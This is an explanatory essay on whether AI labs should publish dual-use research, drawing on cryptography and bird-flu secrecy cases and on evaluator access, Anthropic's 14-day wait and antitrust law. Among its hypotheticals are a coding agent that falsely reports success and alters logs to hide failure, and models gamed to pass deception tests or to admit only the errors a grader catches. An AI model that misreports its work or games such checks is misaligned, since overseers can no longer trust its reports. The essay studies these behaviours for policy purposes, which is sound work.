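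After talking to the National Security Agency (NSA), IBM decided to keep the design criteria secret. Anyone who read them could have worked out the attack, which was useful against many other ciphers, and the United States would have lost some of its advantage in cryptography. The cipher was strong, but the public wasn't told why, and many people suspected that it contained a trap door, a hidden weakness that would let insiders read messages. The NSA's involvement probably added to the suspicion. NIST's *Data Encryption Standard* reports that the government had asked the agency to help evaluate any cipher proposed as the standard.

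Two Israeli researchers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, started investigating the attack in 1988 and soon published it, about 16 years after IBM had it. In *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* (1993), they also applied it to full or shortened versions of several ciphers that others had designed in the meantime. One was FEAL, whose Japanese designers had described it as better than DES in several respects. Biham and Shamir found that almost any change to the structure of DES made it much weaker, and that an eight-round version took two minutes to break on a personal computer.

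Secrecy had clearly harmed safety here, because people trying to build secure ciphers didn't know what to defend against. It is much harder to say whether publication then sped up code-breaking by hostile governments, because they may have found the attack themselves, and intelligence agencies don't announce such things. Outside researchers also went further than IBM had. By 1994, Mitsuru Matsui had developed a related attack that needed less text. Coppersmith recalled that the IBM team had only partly anticipated it, and he recommended a stricter design rule for future ciphers.

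An AI company that sells an honest model but keeps the training method secret is in a similar position to IBM. Customers benefit from the model, but another firm that adapts it for a new purpose may undo the honesty without realising, because that firm doesn't know what made the model honest.

### Public-key encryption at GCHQ

For most of history, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages had to agree on a secret key beforehand. With public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message using a key the recipient has published, but only the recipient has the private key needed to read it.

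James Ellis, a mathematician at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, suggested the idea of public-key cryptography around 1970. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another in 1974, but GCHQ kept all of this work secret. In the United States, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in 1976, along with a method much like Williamson's. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman developed essentially the same method as Cocks in 1977. Rediscovery took two years for Williamson's method and four for Cocks's, compared with about 16 for differential cryptanalysis.

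GCHQ revealed its work on public-key cryptography in December 1997. Ellis had died a few days earlier (Schneier 1998, *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*). Diffie accepted the claim of parallel invention, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*. The release could hardly speed anything up, because the methods had already been public for two decades.

The case is more useful as evidence that secrecy failed to stop strong encryption from spreading around the world and making eavesdropping harder, even though GCHQ had kept its methods secret. It also suggests that an organisation that keeps an idea to itself may miss further uses for it. The Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* credits Diffie and Hellman with also introducing digital signatures, which let a recipient check who sent a message, and describes their ideas as the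 foundation of most security protocols in regular use on the internet. Ellis's colleagues had the encryption methods first, but in 1977 Ellis was still writing that people worried about impostors sending false messages.

### The bird-flu papers

In 2011, two research groups submitted papers on H5N1, a bird flu that is often fatal in people but rarely spreads between them. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin had each made versions that could pass through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. The papers showed that H5N1 could become a pandemic threat and which mutations could help it do so.

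The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, recommended in December 2011 that *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions without the details needed to copy the work. The advice wasn't binding, but both journals held the papers back, as CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* reports. Selected scientists were to get the full versions, according to National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance*. The board was worried about terrorism. It also feared that publication would draw more laboratories into the work and make an accidental release more likely, according to a Nature News report quoted by SEJ (2012).

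Three months later the board changed its mind. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons. The majority now thought that neither paper described a virus both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between mammals. New evidence suggested that knowing the mutations might help health officials spot dangerous strains in birds. And if the United States appeared to be censoring information useful to public health, other countries might stop cooperating on flu.

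The six dissenters thought someone could use the Fouchier paper to do harm in the near term, because the mutated virus seemed about as lethal as the original. They also doubted that surveillance would benefit soon, since existing systems couldn't detect a highly transmissible flu before it spread. Watching for the laboratory mutations might even distract people from more important ones in nature.

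The lack of a working system for giving the full papers only to people who needed them had undermined the original plan, and the board noted that building one raised difficult legal questions. Without it, officials had to choose between showing the details to everyone and withholding them from health workers who might use them. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* reports that the World Health Organization had already advised publishing both papers in full.

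The government accepted the board's new advice in April. American approval alone didn't clear Fouchier's work for publication, because the Dutch government was carrying out its own review (Collins, 2012, *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*). Both papers appeared within a few months.

Nobody has linked an attack or an outbreak to the papers. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because such attacks are so rare that publication could have doubled the risk without anyone noticing. More laboratory work did follow, once leading H5N1 researchers ended a voluntary pause of about a year. But both groups had used well-known techniques, so others could have done similar experiments once they heard that the virus could adapt to mammals. The board had wanted to publish that finding even when it recommended withholding the details.

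### What Wasil and colleagues drew from these fields

Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* (2023), reviewed how biology, cybersecurity and nuclear technology handle dangerous information, and looked for practices that AI laboratories could copy. They thought the NSABB's intervention and the researchers' pause had allowed time to write new safety standards. But some scientists had said they would publish regardless of what the board recommended, and US rules required reviews of such research only if certain government agencies funded it.

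The review includes a more successful example of releasing part of a result. In 2012, scientists discovered a new strain of a highly lethal nerve toxin. They left its genetic sequence out of their first paper but gave it to colleagues so they could quickly develop an antitoxin. This worked without a formal system because the scientists could identify the few people who needed the sequence. The honesty method would be harder to share this way because every developer that trains programming agents needs it.

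In cybersecurity, people who find a software flaw often tell those who can fix it before they tell the public. Response teams also label information by colour, from white, which anyone may see, to red, which the recipient may not pass on. Shevlane and Dafoe warn about borrowing these rules for AI research, and their warning applies especially to training methods, because no patch can make those safe to publish.

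Wasil and colleagues suggested that AI laboratories might win more acceptance for secrecy about dangerous information if they committed to sharing what was clearly safe. They drew the idea from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to seek them in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. That bargain required a way to tell peaceful technology from weapons technology. The AI commitment would cover test findings and perhaps defences against jailbreaks, but not dual-use training methods, which are not clearly safe.

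Wasil and colleagues proposed that each laboratory set up a board to review catastrophic risks, with members from its safety and security teams, and that researchers complete a questionnaire about those risks before publishing. They also wanted laboratories to store withheld findings in private repositories with dated entries. The dates could help researchers get credit later for secret work, as Ellis and his colleagues eventually did, and so reduce the pressure to publish immediately. Laboratories would still have to decide when to release the findings, and GCHQ took more than 20 years to release Ellis's work.

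### How AI differs

A country that had read the Smyth Report still needed uranium, enormous factories and several years to build a bomb. Governments can guard uranium and inspect factories. Wasil and colleagues pointed out that export controls are far less effective on digital files, because people may download a file many times before anyone removes it. A training method is only information, and the rivals that matter most already own the chips to use it, so they could try the honesty method in their next training run. The nuclear record therefore probably understates how quickly publication could affect AI.

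Groves also had powers that no AI company has. Most of the experts on the bomb worked for one government, in wartime and under threat of prosecution, and spies still got the design out. Secrecy held better at GCHQ, where the mathematicians stayed silent for decades. AI researchers mostly work for competing companies and take what they know with them when they change jobs, so releasing a result matters less than it would have in 1945.

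The biggest difference may be how long outsiders take to find the method. They took between two and 16 years to find the secret cryptographic methods, while the guess for the honesty method is four months. By the earlier rough formula for a release's lasting effect, a rival that got a 1.25-fold gain 16 years early would end up about 18 months ahead of where it would otherwise have been, compared with 11 days for the honesty method. The historical figures may be too low, because they come only from secrets that somebody eventually found or revealed, and some discoveries from the 1970s may still be secret.

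## Whether reviewers can sort the results

In the earlier example of ten results, selective release did better than publishing everything only if reviewers misjudged fewer than 40% of them. Nobody appears to have measured how often reviewers of AI research are wrong. Companies review their papers in private, and they rarely learn what would have happened if they had decided differently. Some decisions are much easier than others, though, partly because a reviewer can release part of a result or share it with only some people.

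### What to release, and to whom

The company with the honesty method could stop at any of five levels, each of which includes the ones above it:

| Release level | What readers would learn |
|---|---|
| That an effect exists | Training can stop agents from misreporting their work |
| The measured result | False reports fell from 5% of jobs to 1%, and the model finished more long jobs |
| An outline of the method | The training rewards the model for checking its work and admitting errors |
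| Settings and data | How large each reward is, and which jobs the model trained on |
| Code | Everything needed to run the training |

Suppose a rival would need 120 days to find the method alone. Hearing that it works might save the rival 20 days, and the measured result might save 5 more. The outline might save another 55 days, the settings and data 30, and the code the last 10. By the earlier formula, a 1.25-fold gain makes the rival's research about 9.3% faster on each day that it has the method early. Releasing only the first two levels would then leave the rival about 2 days ahead in the long run. Adding the outline would bring the total to about 7 days, and a full release would bring it to about 11.

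The savings are guesses, but the outline probably does matter most. It also matters most for safety, because another developer can't make its agents more honest just by reading that someone else has done it.

Choosing who sees the results raises a similar problem. Evaluators and government institutes mostly don't train frontier models, so they could read even the code without speeding up any developer, as long as nobody leaked it. They could find mistakes in the method and check the company's claims about it. But other companies' agents would become more honest only if their developers got the method, which would also make those agents better at long jobs. Publishing the method would also give it to university researchers, who could improve it, and to small firms that might never have found it.

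### A clearinghouse for dangerous findings

A company could leave some of these choices to an outside body. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy published in 2024, proposes that anyone who discovers a dangerous capability in an AI model report it to a coordinator, ideally in the US government. The coordinator would pass serious reports to the people best placed to respond, such as a government agency or another AI company.

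In one of the proposal's examples, a developer discovers partway through training that its model can find and exploit flaws in the computers that run critical infrastructure. The developer tells the coordinator, which alerts the federal cybersecurity agency. The agency checks the finding, and the government and AI developers can then use the same capability to find and fix the flaws. The public hears about it later, to give defenders as much time as possible.

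The proposal uses "dual-use" for capabilities that could help people attack or defend, so it deals mainly with misuse. A clearinghouse for training methods would need a different test, such as whether a method's compute-efficiency gain is above 1.1. Even for capabilities, many of the 66 experts interviewed for the proposal thought existing definitions were too vague.

Checking a report on a training method would also cost much more than testing a finished model for hacking skills, because the coordinator would have to train models with and without the method. If it couldn't afford to do that at a realistic scale, it would have to trust the company's figures.

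Since a training method has no separate group of defenders, the coordinator would also have to choose which developers could have it and on what terms. The coordinator would also need a new rule for when to publish, because it couldn't wait for a fix as people do with software flaws.

One possible rule is to publish a method once several developers have found it. A coordinator with dated reports from every company could tell when that happened, and could stop two companies from hiding the same method from each other. Its records would also provide the first direct measurements of how long rediscovery takes. But companies would have to hand over their most valuable secrets, and few would do so unless the law required it. The 2024 proposal covers only US companies, law and government, so a coordinator based on it wouldn't know what Chinese developers had found.

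### Three results to sort

Suppose researchers give a programming agent 400 jobs that it can't finish, because each depends on a file that doesn't exist. The agent reports success on 120, and in 40 of those cases also alters a log to hide the missing file. Customers, governments and other developers would benefit from knowing that the agent deceives people, and could run similar tests on other agents. A rival would learn very little about building a stronger model, although it could train on the jobs. A reviewer should therefore publish the finding, the rates and the design of the test, but show most of the jobs only to evaluators and a government institute.

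The main objection, from Hobbhahn and Chan, is that developers may train their models to pass the test. Keeping some jobs secret, as they suggested, helps to detect this. The company could publish 100 jobs and keep 300 secret. If a later model then gives false reports on 2% of the published jobs and 20% of the secret ones, its developer has probably trained it on the published ones. But if the model has learned to recognise any job with a missing file, it will do well on both sets and may still deceive people about other things.

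An interpretability finding can be harder to divide. Suppose researchers find where a model represents whether a statement is true, which would let a monitor flag outputs the model represents as false. Suppose the same analysis also shows that a fifth of the model's computation has almost no effect on its answers. Other safety researchers could look for the truth signal in their own models, while rivals could remove the unneeded computation from theirs. If half of training compute goes to running the model to produce attempts at tasks, removing a fifth of that half cuts the total by 10%, which improves compute efficiency by a factor of 1/0.9, or about 1.11.

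Even if the paper publishes the truth signal and leaves out the map of wasted computation, which only evaluators would see, a rival may find the waste by repeating the published analysis on its own model. Suppose rivals would otherwise have taken a year to find it, because nobody was looking. Publishing everything would leave a rival about 16 days ahead in the long run. If the shortened paper leads rivals to the waste in two months, they still find it ten months early, which is worth about 13 days, so withholding the map prevents only about 3 of the 16 days. To judge the paper properly, a reviewer has to guess what a good researcher would find next after reading it.

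The last example is an oversight method. Suppose people checking long computer programs find half of the planted errors alone, but 80% with help from a model trained to criticise other models' work. The company then uses the critic's judgements as a reward in training and gets a compute-efficiency gain of 1.5. The safety gain could be very large, since developers are already training models to do work that nobody can fully check. But a rival that would have needed four months to find the method would end up about 21 days ahead.

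The reviewer can't remove the capability content from this result, because the same error-finding that makes the critic useful for oversight also improves training. The honesty method has the same problem. A cautious reviewer might publish how many errors people found with the critic's help, let evaluators and a government institute check the whole method, and offer it in confidence to other frontier developers. But those developers are the most likely to combine it with their own secrets and build more powerful AI sooner. Whether to accept that risk depends on how soon dangerous systems might arrive and how far those developers can be trusted, neither of which a reviewer can learn from the paper.

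### What evaluators may publish

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. In September 2026, Amodei said that these evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as recently as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish.

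The companies worried that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators work, and stopping anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The second measure would protect secrets but make evaluators more dependent on a single company and less able to compare its practices with a rival's.

Another person with knowledge of past evaluations told Reuters that what a company considers crucial intellectual property can overlap with what outsiders need to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions. The honesty method is an example. If its reward favours admitting errors that a grader can catch, the model might learn to admit only those. To warn about this, an evaluator would have to describe the reward, which is the part of the method a rival most wants to know.

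Both companies disputed parts of the account. Anthropic said the claim that it sought significant control didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. Evaluators it had worked with before would choose their methods, draw their own conclusions and decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve whole reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators can say whether it made major redactions. Reuters had also seen a contract that stopped an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

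Zvi Mowshowitz thought the promise of employee-like access had not been fully kept, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to hide. Evaluators can still be useful with less access. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack, but the work took six days over three visits. They got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. A reviewer who read only what OpenAI first provided would have missed some of the evidence.

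Before Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, he had published model reports hundreds of pages long. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, highlighted his admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". A company that can approve an evaluator's report still has much of that choice.

### Anthropic's 14-day wait

Reviewers can also try to sort research by its purpose before it produces results. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, he thought even a short delay would stop a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation.

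Safety, alignment and security research are exempt, so a new model could start work on something like the honesty method on its first day. If it found the method, safety research would have given Anthropic a better way to train its next model. A stricter rule would also stop the company from using dual-use findings in capability work until the 14 days were over, but someone would still have to decide which findings were dual-use.

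The newsletter Tech Trenches objected that Anthropic itself decides what counts as capability work and what counts as safety work. Amodei had written that an evaluator could judge the distinction, but the newsletter noted that he hadn't said whether anyone would check the 14 days or publish a record of which jobs used the new model. An embedded evaluator with that record could at least check whether the company followed its own definition.

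Other critics thought the wait was too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculated that if Anthropic were six model generations away from being unable to stop its AI, 14-day waits would delay that point by only 84 days. Amodei wants a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days for all frontier developers. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, that period would also exempt safety work, and Anthropic's own measures are experiments, not permanent commitments. A longer wait would need more outside checking because it would give companies a stronger reason to describe their work as safety research.

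Amodei announced the wait in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). In the same essay, he wrote that other companies could adopt safety methods once someone published them, and described this as one way Anthropic could make the whole industry safer. He acknowledged that being ahead also speeds up the field. He didn't suggest a similar wait for rivals that adopt a published method, and it is hard to see how Anthropic could impose one.

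Anthropic had already tried to sort research automatically. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Fable 5 would silently switch some requests about advanced AI development to a less capable model, according to its system card, a 319-page document about the model's safety. Researchers and other users protested, and the company agreed to be more open about the switching. Someone training a small model to study deception would make many of the same requests as someone training a stronger commercial model, so an automatic filter could easily obstruct safety work too. Switching models silently made this worse, because a researcher might have blamed the idea for a failed experiment when the cause was the weaker model.

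### How review goes wrong

A rival can use a redaction to work out where to look. Suppose a rival has ten equally promising ideas for making agents honest and needs two weeks to test each one. If exactly one works, the rival will test 5.5 ideas on average to find it, which takes 11 weeks. If the text around a redaction rules out seven of the ideas, the average falls to two ideas and four weeks. OpenAI lets evaluators say that it made major redactions, which is more honest than hiding them but can give rivals the same kind of clue. The original plan for the bird-flu papers had a similar weakness.

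A reviewer can reduce this risk by publishing a short summary written from scratch instead of a report with pieces missing. But readers then can't see how much the company left out, so an outside evaluator needs to compare the summary with the full report.

Individually harmless results can also be dangerous in combination. One company might publish a way to detect false reports, another a collection of failed programming jobs, and a third a reward that encourages models to admit uncertainty. None would improve training much alone, but together they might give a rival most of the honesty method. If 20 related papers are already public, a reviewer checking the next one has to consider 20 pairs and 190 groups of three that include it. AI systems that can read all the papers and test combinations will make it easier for rivals to put the results together, although reviewers could use them too.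 There doesn't seem to be a documented case of an AI publication review failing this way, but companies keep most of their reviews private, so this is weak reassurance.

Reviewers may also have a commercial interest in the decision. Outside evaluators, for example, may want the company to invite them back. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators have very privileged access but "know that it comes at a cost".

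METR and Redwood were unusually open about this problem. They said that OpenAI's comments on their Hugging Face report had led them to change its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone, but that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They also said that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators after a serious incident had affected what they wrote and redacted. A publicly funded evaluator would depend less on any one company's money, but would still need the company's cooperation unless the law guaranteed access.

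Reviewers will find it hardest to prevent mistakes that take years to appear. In 2017, even a careful reviewer would probably have approved the paper on human feedback, whose experiments used Atari games and simulated robots. The reviewer could not have known how much language models would improve in the five years before ChatGPT.

Reviewers also get very little feedback on their decisions. It may take years for anyone to build on a result they publish, and they can't see what would have happened if they had published one they withheld. They could improve slowly by writing down, for each result, how large a gain they expect and how soon they think rivals will find it. When a rival later publishes the same method, they can check both predictions. This would work best for methods that rivals rediscover within months, and worst for the unexpected findings where a mistake matters most.

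### Sharing and antitrust law

Even if reviewers decide that only a few developers should see a result, company lawyers may stop those developers from sharing it. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors that reduce competition. Just Security, an online law journal, reports that the law is too unclear for companies' lawyers to let technical staff contact their counterparts at other companies about security problems. Although OpenAI had seen no need for an antitrust waiver, Amodei said governments might need to provide limited exemptions, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI*.

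US enforcers have generally been sceptical of an antitrust exemption. An article on Mondaq quotes Andrew Ferguson, the Federal Trade Commission chairman, as saying that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that large companies could use it to keep out smaller ones. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law could accommodate cooperation on safety and offered to meet any frontier developer with a specific concern. Two former Biden administration enforcers, Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, also saw no need for special treatment. Kanter said the law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security.

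Woodward pointed to a 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity as a possible model. Under that statement, companies that shared technical information about threats were unlikely to break antitrust law if they didn't also exchange information about prices, output or business plans. A similar statement for AI would probably let companies share the deception test and its results. Discussing model capabilities, training investment and release dates would be riskier because those affect what companies sell and when. The honesty method falls between these because it fixes a safety problem but also improves a commercial product.

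Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though many wanted official guidance. One noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Guidance would reassure companies about what the government might do, but a private company could still sue them.

Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff want to go further. On July 23, 2026, they introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). An announcement from Banks's office, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), presents the bill mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage and lists Google and several AI safety groups among its supporters. But the bill also covers weapons, attacks on infrastructure and AI that escapes human oversight, including through deception.

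The bill would let companies exchange information about these risks in good faith if protecting against them was the "exclusive purpose", meaning that only an insubstantial part of the exchange could serve any other purpose. The recipient would have to use the information for security and have reasonable internal controls to limit other uses. If sued, the companies would have to prove good faith and exclusive purpose. Companies could also agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI if they first gave the Justice Department written notice, which the government would have to keep from the public. The attorney general could still ask a court to stop any arrangement that was likely to increase the overall risk.

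A company could probably share the deception test under these rules, but sharing the honesty method would be much harder. The method addresses deception, so it might count as information about a covered risk. But a rival would also use it to sell agents that finish more long jobs, and a court might well consider that a substantial purpose. Internal controls wouldn't help much, because the rival can't use the method to reduce deception without also making its agents more capable. The bill would therefore most clearly protect the results that reviewers already find easy to release, and judges would have to decide on the rest.
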